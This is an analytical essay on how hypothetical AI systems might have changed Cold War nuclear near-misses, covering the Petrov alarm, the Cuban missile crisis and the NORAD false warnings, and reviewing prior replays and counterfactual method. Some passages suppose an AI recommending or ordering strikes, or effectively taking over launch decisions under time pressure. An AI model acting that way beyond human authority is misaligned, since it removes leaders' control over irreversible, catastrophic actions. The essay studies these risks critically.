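# Replaying Cold War nuclear near-misses with AI: would it have averted or worsened them?

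## What does it mean to replay a near-miss with AI?

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought the alarm was false, and he was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. Suppose Petrov had also had an AI system in the bunker that compared each alert with the heat signatures of real launches. It might have labelled the alert as sunlight within seconds, ending the incident before Petrov had anything to decide. It might also have confirmed five missiles with high confidence, in which case Petrov would have had to overrule both the satellites and the AI.

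A replay is a thought experiment in which we keep a historical incident as it was, add a specified AI system, and ask what would have followed. Replays usually use Cold War near-misses, which are incidents that could have led to the use of nuclear weapons but did not. The general question is whether AI would have made them more or less dangerous.

Present-day policy leans on these near-misses. Nearly everyone wants a "human in the loop" on nuclear use, and the journalist Joshua Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, remarks that the human people have in mind is presumably someone like Petrov. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* replays three of the incidents and concludes that AI might have started a nuclear war in each. But the AI in that essay has the power to launch. Its author also grants that AI could serve as a check on human thinking,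 which would be a different system in a different role. A replay therefore has to specify the AI's role first.

### From sensor to launch

A warning starts with detection. Satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later, when it climbs over their horizon. In 1960 neither side had working warning satellites, so detection depended on radar alone. Computers turn the signals into an estimate of how many missiles are coming, where they came from and where they are heading. An intercontinental missile needs about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a submarine near the coast can need less than half of that, so all the later steps have to fit into that time.

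The estimate goes to the watch officer, the person on duty who judges whether a warning is real and passes it on. Watch officers can check whether other sensors agree and whether the equipment is working. They also weigh things that no sensor measures, as Petrov did. Marion Messmer of Chatham House, a London policy institute, writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that Petrov found it unlikely that the United States would attack with only five missiles, and knew that the warning system was new and relatively untested.

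Commanders then receive a report and confer, and they may raise the readiness of their forces while they do. A report is always shorter than the evidence behind it, and doubts are easy to leave out. The other side's satellites and spies may notice the higher readiness, and its analysts may take it for preparation to attack.

A leader then decides how to respond. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A president who believed a warning might have only a few minutes to choose between waiting and launching on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before any warhead lands. Launching on warning makes false alarms so dangerous because a leader who does it, instead of waiting for the first explosion, will find out too late that the alarm was false.

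Execution is the last step. The order goes out in code, and the crews check it and fire. Nobody can call a ballistic missile back after launch.

Two of the incidents fit this chain badly. The officers of the submarine B-59 had a nuclear torpedo on board and American warships overhead, and they would have made any decision on the submarine itself, with no satellite or general involved. The NATO exercise Able Archer 83 involved no missile alarm, and the danger lay in how Soviet intelligence might interpret a rehearsal.

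### Three roles for an AI

An AI system in early warning works at the detection step. Early warning means the satellites, radars and computers that detect and report a missile attack, and it is already partly automated. Rana Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes the American systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches and human operators interpret the results. An AI could separate missiles from false tracks by speed, shape and altitude, compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or flag readings that point to a broken sensor. Flagging broken sensors would matter because technical failures caused several of the Cold War false alarms.

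A decision-support system interprets information or recommends actions while a person decides. It covers more of the chain, since that person can be the watch officer, a commander or the leader. Messmer argues that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to calm things down. Agahi worries that software may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a real threat. Another danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite visible evidence against it. Much of the disagreement is about what people would do with the extra minutes. The AI would have helped if they used that time to look for reasons to doubt the warning, but not if everyone simply came to expect an answer sooner.

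Automated response takes over the leader's decision. The system launches, or orders a launch, under set conditions without a further human decision. People made their decision earlier, when they wrote the conditions, without knowing the circumstances in which the system would act.

In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Jack Shanahan (2026), a retired Air Force general, follows American military usage in separating nuclear command and control, the authority over the weapons, from NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), the hardware and software that support it. Automated response gives AI some of that authority. Using AI in early warning or decision support leaves the authority with the same person but changes what that person believes. Shanahan suspects that this second use carries the more consequential risks, through faster decisions and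 AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true".

The three roles are formally distinct, but time pressure can merge them. Messmer recalls that in 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were in the loop. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) raises a similar concern about nuclear command, where it is unclear what human control means if AI has shortened the time for a decision so much that people must rely on AI to keep up. An officer with forty seconds to decide and a recommendation on the screen is formally using decision support, but in practice this may be close to automated response.

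This is why a replay has to specify the AI system's role, what data it gets, what it shows to whom, and who can overrule it. The type of system also matters. Messmer contrasts rules-based systems, which follow fixed rules and so give the same answer each time, with neural networks, which learn patterns from data and whose decisions are hard to explain. Someone who knew a rules-based system's rules and its inputs that night in 1983 could more or less work out what it would have done. With a neural network, nearly everything would depend on the training data, and Messmer points out that little data from nuclear crises exists.

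### The incidents

Seven incidents make up the set.

- **5 October 1960:** a new American radar in Greenland picks up the rising moon, and its computers report a missile attack.
- **27 October 1962:** during the Cuban missile crisis, US Navy ships force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware of its nuclear torpedo.
- **23 May 1967:** a solar storm disrupts American warning radars, and officers suspect Soviet jamming.
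- **9 November 1979:** a training scenario shows up on live American warning screens as a large Soviet attack.
- **3 June 1980:** a faulty computer chip fills American displays with missiles that do not exist.
- **26 September 1983:** Soviet satellites report the five missiles that Petrov disbelieves.
- **November 1983:** NATO rehearses the release of nuclear weapons in Able Archer 83, and some Soviet forces go on higher alert.

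Many lists of near-misses also include the alert of 25 January 1995, when Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. That alert falls outside the Cold War because the Soviet Union had dissolved three years earlier. Historians disagree about how dangerous some of the seven near-misses were, especially Able Archer.

### What "averted" can mean

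None of these incidents ended in nuclear use, so if a replay is scored in the obvious way, by its ending alone, an AI could only match the historical outcome or do worse.

"Averted" therefore has to mean only that, with the AI, the danger would have ended earlier or war would have been less likely. "Worsened" means that the danger would have lasted longer or war would have been more likely.

Nobody can tell from a single run of events how likely war was. Suppose that an incident had a one in a hundred chance of ending in war, and that an AI would have cut this to one in a thousand. (These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.) The AI would have removed nine-tenths of the danger, yet about 99 times out of 100 the incident would have ended peacefully with or without it. So Petrov's correct judgment does not show that there was no risk for an AI to reduce. But anyone who claims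 that an AI would have reduced the risk has to identify a step that could have gone wrong and explain how the AI would have changed it.

The two measures can also conflict. An AI that cleared most false alarms in thirty seconds but occasionally confirmed one as real with great confidence would shorten the typical incident while raising the chance of war. The chance of war must then count for more, since shortening an alarm is useful mainly because it leaves less time for a fatal mistake.

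A replay can also validly find that AI would have made no difference. Better sorting of radar tracks would not have helped the officers of B-59, who had none. An AI might also have repeated a check that people made anyway and reached the same answer a little faster. Such findings are probably underrated because they are dull, and writers imagining AI in a nuclear crisis will be tempted to leave them out.

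### What governments have promised

The question has practical relevance because governments have taken the possibility of using AI with nuclear weapons seriously enough to make statements about it. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to Dawn's *Xi says China ready to work with Trump administration for 'smooth transition'*.

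No emergency prompted Biden and Xi's declaration. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports Sullivan's explanation that neither country seemed about to hand its weapons to AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* makes clear that the declaration was not a formal agreement.

The sentence also covers only one step between sensor and launch, the leader's decision. It is incompatible at least with fully automated response, but it does not limit an AI that classifies radar tracks or estimates for a president how likely an attack is. Messmer writes that the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but the wording does not go that far, since a president who launches because a program advised it has still, in the literal sense, kept human control.

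Two years on, no government has made the principle binding. Governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own, but have made no formal commitments to renounce one, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Broader nuclear diplomacy has also gone badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and that spring the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document.

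Washington and Beijing have continued to talk, agreeing in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen in November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His statement is the American account, and it is broader but vaguer than the 2024 sentence. He mentioned unspecified "other safeguards" and did not refer to nuclear weapons. Shanahan had hoped in September that the meeting might start turning the 2024 principle into concrete measures. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published the same month as the summit, also focused on the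 need for operational safeguards.

### AI in nuclear command systems in late 2026

Governments keep most details of nuclear command secret, so any account of AI's role in it is incomplete, and little has been documented. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp (2026) judge that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their example of continuing nuclear work is cybersecurity for NC3, the nearest thing to a documented use. It protects the command chain but does not assess warnings or advise anyone.

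The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, sounds more alarmed. It warns that AI is already moving into intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. But it lists functions rather than named systems, and its examples of such uses come from conventional wars, in Ukraine and Iran. The two accounts are compatible if AI has spread through the work around nuclear command but has barely reached command itself. That work still matters because a commander's picture of a crisis comes largely from it.

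Some projects are closer to the replays but are not documented as being in use. Agahi reports that in 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. This is almost exactly the kind of AI one would want in a replay of the 1960 near-miss. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. However, Golden Dome is for missile defence, and deciding to shoot at an incoming missile is different from deciding to launch one.

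The most detailed public document is a request for bids from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with responses due by 24 September 2026, calls for software that merges radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats, and displays new data within five seconds, preferably two. The alerts must carry confidence scores and show where the data came from, which would have been useful to Petrov. The request is not specifically about nuclear attack, and it isn't evidence that such software works. The output should go to human operators as pictures and to other machines as data that can "drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows", so one product might serve as early warning and decision support and also feed an automated system.

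Other ideas are only proposals. Agahi suggests ways to match infrared signatures and spot faulty sensors, and Messmer calls for every nuclear-armed state to adopt the Biden–Xi position. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to run "fail-safe reviews" that take AI into account. These are independent checks that nuclear systems are protected against accidental or unauthorised use. Nearly all of this public record is American. Russia and China disclose much less about their command systems, and five of the seven incidents depended on what American or Soviet warning equipment showed the people monitoring it.

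## Who has run this exercise, and why do they disagree?

Few people have written a replay at any length. The longest is a 1997 master's thesis, which puts an AI adviser into two Cold War crises and reaches a strongly favourable verdict. The Brookings commentary, written after Biden and Xi's declaration of November 2024, is only a few pages long and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about three crises. Both cover the Cuban missile crisis, and their accounts of the events mostly agree, but their conclusions differ because the writers imagine different kinds of AI.

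The crisis began in October 1962, when American reconnaissance photographs showed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy decided early that the missiles had to be removed, and set up a group of advisers called the Executive Committee, or ExCom, to work out how. Nearly all his advisers favoured air strikes, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade and quiet negotiation with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after Kennedy offered to remove American missiles from Turkey and never to invade Cuba.

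### An AI adviser for Kennedy

The thesis is *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (1997) by Russ Berkoff, a US Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. Berkoff was looking for uses for AI and mostly found them. He wanted to tell software engineers what policymakers needed, and to persuade government and business to pay for it. His distribution list included President Clinton and Bill Gates.

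In 1995 Gavin Duffy and Seth Tucker surveyed how AI methods might help prevent crises and wars, and *Agent Models of Political Interactions* (2008) lists the missile crisis as a typical scenario in research on "political AI". Berkoff later asked a narrower question, whether American leaders would have decided differently with help from an AI.

Berkoff took much of his imaginary machine from a 1995 US Air Force technology forecast. The machine is a set of software agents that search databases, track events, store past decisions and simulate how foreign leaders will react. It supports decision-makers, and he wants it to aim for an "80% solution" and leave the rest to human interpretation. He knows that engineers build their own biases into software, so he proposes that a bipartisan committee agree on the AI's assumptions and keep them open to inspection. He also worries about something close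 to automation bias, that people will become so attached to an expensive, sophisticated system that they will hardly consider anything outside its output.

Berkoff examines decisions by leaders, their groups of advisers and the large organisations that serve them. For each, he lists "impediments" to good decisions, taken from psychology and organisation theory. Leaders trust vivid memories and stereotypes, and bend new information to fit what they already believe. Advisers conform to one another and to the boss. Organisations follow standard procedures and protect their own interests. He then asks what an AI would have changed in real decisions by each. For the Cuban crisis, he considers three decisions by Kennedy, three by ExCom and two by the Navy.

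Kennedy's first decision was that the missiles must go. Berkoff sees it as a hasty reaction by a man who felt that Khrushchev had lied to him. The AI would have simulated the demand, shown that it backed Khrushchev into a corner, and suggested ways to leave him more room. With ExCom, the AI would have kept neglected questions on the agenda. The CIA had reported that the storage bunkers for nuclear warheads were unfinished, and the advisers inferred that no warheads had arrived. An AI would have asked whether the Soviets might be keeping them somewhere else. With the Navy, it would have exposed disobedience. Kennedy wanted the blockade line closer to Cuba so that Soviet ships would take longer to reach it, while the admirals, in Berkoff's telling, found reasons to stay 500 miles out. (He makes a similar argument about the Navy's anti-submarine procedures, which bear on B-59.)

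His other case is the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, which began when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Late in the war, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, and a small group of officials raised the readiness of American forces worldwide to warn off the Soviet Union. Berkoff says they had about an hour. He thinks an AI could have offered milder options in that time, such as alerting only selected forces, which might have stayed out of the newspapers. It might also have spotted the Arab attack in advance, making the alert unnecessary. Less convincingly, he has the AI advise Kissinger to resupply Israel at once, which he expects would have discouraged the Soviets from backing Egypt. Resupplying Israel could just as well have hastened Egypt's defeat and drawn the Soviets in.

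Berkoff concludes that AI would have improved decisions on all three levels and might have averted both crises. He bases his method on arguments from two political scientists. James Fearon argues that an imagined comparison case doesn't need exhaustive detail, as long as readers know what is supposed to vary. Stephen Van Evera argues that every counterfactual prediction rests on a theory, so anyone persuaded by the prediction has accepted the theory.

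Van Evera's point is also the best place to start in criticizing the thesis. Berkoff defines the AI as impartial and guided by probabilities, lists leaders' biases, and finds that an impartial adviser would have corrected each one, a result that follows almost automatically from his definition. He writes that AI "has shown" these benefits, although he never ran any software. He also assumes that leaders change their minds when they see better analysis, but his own account of 1973 is evidence against this. Kissinger was sure that the Arabs would not start a war they could not win, and Berkoff thinks he would probably have missed the threat even if more of the warning signs had reached him. It is unclear why the same signs would have convinced him if they had come from a computer.

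The AI might also have shared the mistake. Berkoff quotes a 1971 handbook in which the CIA told analysts that Arab soldiers lacked the physical and cultural qualities for effective military service. If the AI had been trained on the agency's files, its training data would have included that handbook.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect the opposite of what Berkoff hoped. They think current AI systems amplify leaders' cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overload people with information during a crisis. Paul Slovic, a psychologist, helped establish the research on biases in judgement, and Berkoff's bibliography includes a collection he co-edited.

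### What the adviser might have cost

Berkoff leaves some of his concessions out of his conclusion. The most important concerns Kennedy's precautions against accidental war. Kennedy distrusted official advice after his advisers led him into the Bay of Pigs, a failed invasion of Cuba by CIA-backed exiles in 1961. During the missile crisis he drew information from several channels, opened a private line to the Soviet ambassador, and overrode a plan to attack the air-defence base that had shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

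Berkoff treats this distrust as a bias because it came from one vivid experience. He writes that an AI would have given Kennedy a more balanced view, "which could have caused him to forgo the extensive safety mechanisms" that Kennedy had put in place against a nuclear confrontation. Berkoff does not count this as a drawback, but he also says that accidents would still have been a threat, and that without the safeguards an accident would have been more likely to lead to war.

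Kennedy gave ExCom time to argue, and its members changed their minds several times. Berkoff also concedes that an AI might have shortened their timetable by discovering that nuclear warheads were already on the island. The added pressure "could have catapulted them to favor a surgical strike", meaning an air attack on the missile sites. He adds that AI might equally have helped them agree sooner on a less confrontational response. Later he suggests that it would have steered them away from an air strike by showing early that bombing could not destroy every missile.

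In the thesis, the discovery of the warheads has two opposite effects. In one passage it hurries ExCom towards bombing, and in another it is a reason for restraint, because Soviet commanders in Cuba might fire whatever survived. Both reactions are believable, since an adviser who hoped to destroy the missiles before they were ready would have wanted to move faster, while one who feared a desperate Soviet officer would have wanted to hold back. More accurate information would not have settled whether to bomb, and much would have depended on who spoke first and how the AI worded its report.

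The missiles in Turkey raise a similar problem. Berkoff calls Kennedy's willingness to give them up one of the most pivotal decisions of the crisis and says it helped end it. He then imagines the AI finding a way to keep the missiles out of the bargain and spare Kennedy the loss of credibility. Elsewhere he says AI would have made a negligible difference, because Kennedy would not risk nuclear war for obsolete weapons. He also says it would have recommended removing them before the crisis. Early removal might have helped, although Kennedy would then have had less to offer Khrushchev in October. Talking him out of the trade in the final days would have ruled out a settlement that worked.

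### A machine trained on the doctrine of the day

The AI in the Brookings commentary has learned the "prevailing ideas, doctrines, and procedures of the day", perhaps from large numbers of imaginary scenarios that reflected the conventional wisdom. In 1962 Americans regarded the Western Hemisphere as closed to hostile powers, and no sensor could rule out warheads in Cuba. A cautious AI that followed doctrine would therefore have favored destroying the missiles before they became operational. Soviet troops on the island or submarine crews nearby might have responded with nuclear weapons.

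The other two replays have similar results. In September 1983, the AI might have interpreted five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership, whereas Petrov thought five were too few for a real attack. During Able Archer, Soviet forces readied real warheads in response to NATO's dummy ones. The AI would probably have recommended an American nuclear alert, but Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, advised against responding in kind.

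The author concludes only that AI "might have elected to start a nuclear war" each time, and admits that a very good AI might have shown more restraint than some people would have. In the Cuban replay, the AI's first move is a conventional air strike, which the author addresses by arguing that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should also cover conventional attacks on nuclear weapons.

A bigger difficulty is that the commentary compares a typical machine with an exceptional person. The AI reaches the conclusion most officials of the time reached, while the human is the one who disagreed with them. In Petrov's case, the author says outright that a different officer would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion too. A doctrine-trained AI would then have been no worse than most of the people who might have been on duty that night. It would still be dangerous because it would replace the occasional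 officer like Petrov, and how dangerous depends on how common such officers are. The AI's role matters as well. With power to order the attack, it could have started a war in 1962, whereas as an adviser it would have joined a majority that Kennedy overruled anyway.

Berkoff and the Brookings author disagree most over Kennedy's memory of the Bay of Pigs. Berkoff treats it as a distortion for the AI to correct. The Brookings author counts it, along with seeing combat in the Second World War, among the experiences that made Kennedy more cautious than his advisers. Both descriptions fit the evidence, since Kennedy did generalise from one humiliating episode and the generalisation happened to be useful. A system designed to remove biases from a leader's judgement would have to distinguish the harmful ones from the protective ones, and nobody in October 1962 could have reliably told it which were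 which.

Unlike the impartial analyst, the doctrine-trained machine has a precedent among the Cold War systems in these accounts. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes VRYAN, a computer program that the Kremlin had the KGB develop to track the balance of power between the superpowers. It was supposed to notify Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority, so whoever wrote its instructions had already assumed that such a moment could come.

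*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats a suggestion that an AI programmed to treat governments as rational actors might have made mistakes in the missile crisis that officials on both sides avoided. Berkoff, by contrast, thinks Kennedy himself was too inclined to see Khrushchev as a rational actor, and that the AI would have corrected him with a realistic profile of Khrushchev and of decision-making in Moscow. He doesn't explain where the profile would have come from.

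### Those who came close

Other writers take up parts of the question without running a full replay. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of AI and nuclear war that considered the future rather than past crises. *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (Calabria, 2026) cites the study's forecast that an AI could be giving advice by 2040. Edward Geist, who co-wrote the RAND study, described a different danger in a World Economic Forum article (2018). If one country's AI seems able to find all of its rival's weapons, the rival may fear a disarming first strike and become quicker to launch. The AI would then make war more likely even if it advised nobody. A replay that gives Kennedy an AI adviser and asks only what he would have done misses this danger, because Khrushchev never learns about the AI.

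*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens by asking what the missile crisis would look like "at machine speed", but its experiment tested whether knowing how far a rival has adopted AI changes crisis strategy. In early 2023, 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played one side of an invented crisis between two nuclear powers. Some knew the rival's level of AI adoption and the others did not. Everything else was the same. The two groups' crisis strategies did not differ significantly, though the players without that knowledge put more weight on diplomatic contact. With 29 players, only a large difference would have been likely to show up. The players also had no AI of their own to consult, so the result is weak evidence about how an AI in the White House would affect a crisis.

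CSIS also argues that because wars and serious crises are rare, an algorithm that learns from the historical record will seldom predict one. Training on doctrine might produce an AI that treats every ambiguous signal as an attack, while training on events might produce one that almost never detects an attack. The second AI would have been right about every false alarm of the Cold War, but it would probably miss a real attack too. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* reports that China is investing in AI decision support partly to avoid missing a real disarming attack.

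A paper in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* considers AI in a crisis like that of 1962. According to Scimex's press summary, *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, its authors think AI could usefully offer an unemotional perspective and help work out an opponent's motives. They want it to complement human judgement, because it cannot feel the fear or trust that influence people's decisions. That could be a strength or a weakness, depending on how fear affected decisions in 1962. If fear made Kennedy careful, an AI adviser would have needed some other reason for caution.

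In *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (2022), the political scientist James Johnson applies the method to future crises. He builds three scenarios in which new technology pushes a crisis between nuclear powers towards war: an AI-enhanced cyber-attack on command networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a cyber-attack by a third party posing as someone else, and disinformation that undermines confidence in a country's nuclear forces. He wants to make planners doubt that they can control events. He also recommends re-examining past close calls for the same purpose, since people who know how a crisis ended tend to think it had to end that way. His scenarios can reveal dangers that planners have missed, but they cannot show whether AI would have made a particular past crisis safer.

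Hardly any of this work draws on evidence of how AI systems actually decide, because until recently there was little to use. Authors had to invent the AI and could choose one that suited their argument. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) aims to provide such evidence by putting language models into simulated nuclear crises.

### Rules for imagined history

Political scientists have worked out rules for limiting this freedom. Fearon's "Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science" (1991) starts from the claim that nobody can explain a single event without counterfactuals. To claim that Kennedy's caution prevented an air strike is to claim that a less cautious president would have ordered one. Replays only state the kind of counterfactual that historians often leave implicit. Fearon wants the imagined case stated so that others can criticize it.

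Fearon also discusses cotenability, the requirement that the imagined change be compatible with everything else the counterfactual keeps fixed. When we say that a match would have lit if someone had struck it, we assume that it would still have been dry. That assumption fails if the only way to strike it was to reach into a bucket of water. Cotenability was at issue in a well-known dispute in economic history. Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 how the American economy would have grown without railways, and supposed that motor vehicles might have come sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention good enough to predict early motor vehicles would probably also predict the railways that Fogel had ruled out.

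The same objection applies to putting AI in 1962. A country able to build Berkoff's adviser would have had computers decades ahead of their time, and probably better satellites and code-breaking too. It might have noticed the missiles on their way to Cuba, in which case there would have been no crisis to replay. Berkoff himself suggests that AI would have detected the missiles earlier and let the United States respond before the crisis began. The decisions he examines also depend on one another. He says that if the AI had softened Kennedy's opening demand, Kennedy would not have needed his precautions or faced pressure to trade the Turkish missiles. Yet he analyses the precautions and the trade as though the opening demand had stayed the same.

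Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed a fuller set of tests in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), and Johnson applies them to his scenarios. An author should state exactly what changes and what outcome is in question. The change should disturb as few well-established facts as possible, which Tetlock and Belkin call the minimal-rewrite rule. The principles that connect the change to the outcome should be cotenable, meaning that they can all hold true together and alongside the change. They should also agree with established theory and known statistical patterns, and have implications that can be checked against real events. Berkoff's central principle is that impartial analysis changes leaders' minds, so checking its implications would mean looking at what real leaders did with unwelcome analysis. His chapter on Kissinger begins to do this, but it counts against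 his principle.

The minimal-rewrite rule and cotenability conflict here. The smallest change is to give one office a finished AI and leave the rest of 1962 alone. The AI's arrival is a miracle, but a fairly harmless one, because nothing else in the story depends on it. If American industry instead develops the AI over many years, the story is more realistic, but the incident may never happen. The miracle is the better choice for a replay, since the purpose is to learn about the incident. The replay must still account for the AI's training, because a present-day language model would have been trained on histories of the missile crisis, including how it ended.

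### What every replay should specify

Six items would make claims like Berkoff's and the Brookings author's comparable.

- Role: early warning, decision support or automated response.
- Training: what the AI learned from, and up to what date. Messmer warns that a system trained on other kinds of crisis may misread a nuclear one, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes the blunter point that no data on fighting nuclear wars exists. The AI must have learned from some substitute, and the author should name it.
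- Inputs: which reports and sensor readings reached the AI at the time, with their historical errors left in. An AI that knows where the Soviet warheads are has information that ExCom lacked.
- Authority: whether it can only recommend, or can also block or order an action, and who can overrule it.
- Error rates: how often it would take a false alarm for an attack, how often it would miss a real attack, and whether it tends to err at the same moments as the sensors and the people.
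- Human users: who sees the output, how long they have, what they know about its past performance, and what it costs them to disagree with it.

Authors neglect error rates more than anything else. Berkoff does not describe the AI giving bad advice in any of his eight Cuban decisions. He does not mean his "80% solution" as a measure of accuracy, but if each recommendation independently had an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that all eight were sound would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

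A filled-in specification for ExCom might have the AI give advice from 16 October 1962, with no other power. It would have learned only from documents that existed by then, and it would read what ExCom's members read. It would err about as often as a good staff officer, and often in the same direction, since both learned from the same files. The members could ignore it without penalty.

An AI like that would probably have recommended an air strike in the first days, because the doctrine and most of the officials supported one. It might have noticed that unfinished bunkers were weak evidence that there were no warheads. Kennedy resisted nearly all his human advisers, so he would probably have resisted the AI too. The main danger would have been its speed. If it had given ExCom a polished plan for an air strike on the first afternoon, the members who later changed their minds might have had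 less time to reconsider. On this specification, the AI would probably have made little difference to the outcome and, if anything, made the crisis slightly more dangerous.

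## Would AI have caught the American false warnings of 1960 to 1980?

The American false warnings leave less room for speculation than the Cuban crisis, because engineers investigated the faults afterwards and made changes to prevent them from recurring. A hypothetical AI can therefore be compared with those repairs.

False warnings were routine. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command in Colorado that watches for missiles, shared its warnings with the Pentagon, a backup command post in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. When something suspicious appeared, duty officers at the four posts held a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The last level, a "missile attack conference", would have brought in the president.

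*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the official counts for January 1979 to June 1980. Duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 to assess detections that might have threatened North America. Four cases reached a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Officers held about seven conferences a day, nearly all about harmless events, so people and fairly simple rules were already filtering out almost all of these events. How much AI could have added depends on the type of fault.

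### The moon over Greenland

The false warning of 1960 came from a misread radar signal. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) radar at Thule, in Greenland, had been operating for only a few days. It swept the sky with two fans of radio beams, one above the other, so that a computer could estimate the path of anything that climbed through them. On 5 October the rising moon entered the lower fan. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar has sent out more pulses, and the computer can mistake the late echo for a more recent pulse reflected by something much nearer.

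The alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, says the staff treated it as false because the computer predicted no impact points. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same reason and adds that SAC reacted the same way. Neither history records how long the staff took to reach that judgment. Popular accounts are more dramatic. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) puts the certainty of the warning at 99.9 percent, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers poised on the runways. The official histories mention neither detail, though official historians had some reason to make the episode sound calm.

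AI looks promising here because the radar had detected a real object and the computer had only misidentified it. Software that classifies signals could have compared the echo's strength and movement with those of a missile. The moon took 20 minutes to move from the lower fan to the upper one, which is far too slow for a missile. But the radar's designers aimed for at least 15 minutes' warning, so an officer who waited for the second fan might have waited too long.

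Training the AI would have been the bigger difficulty, because after a few days of operation there were hardly any recordings of false alarms to learn from. Engineers would have had to simulate them, and they would have included echoes from the moon only if they had thought of it. In Ray's summary, the Air Force's 1957 requirement was for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, and the moon is not mentioned. If someone had thought of the moon, AI would have been unnecessary, because astronomers can predict its position years ahead and a simple filter can block its echoes. NORAD eventually made a repair of this kind.

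Later false alarms came from electrical noise produced by vehicles near the antennas and some of the maintenance equipment, so engineers fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and moved the equipment into screened rooms. Then satellites and their fragments set off alarms in both fans, as a missile would, until another modification in July 1961. The Air Force had also postponed Thule's tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms, to save money. Construction of the radar began the same month as the moon alarm. It would have given NORAD new information about the object, whereas a classifier could only have reinterpreted the echoes NORAD already had.

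A classifier might have done more good on 3 October 1979. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit, and this time the computer did predict an impact. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom called the experience "chilling" and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Software that recognised falling debris might have spared him the call, as might better orbit calculations. NORAD tracked more than 4,000 objects in space, but its computers were too weak to use the more accurate methods it had planned for most of them, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by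 Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office.

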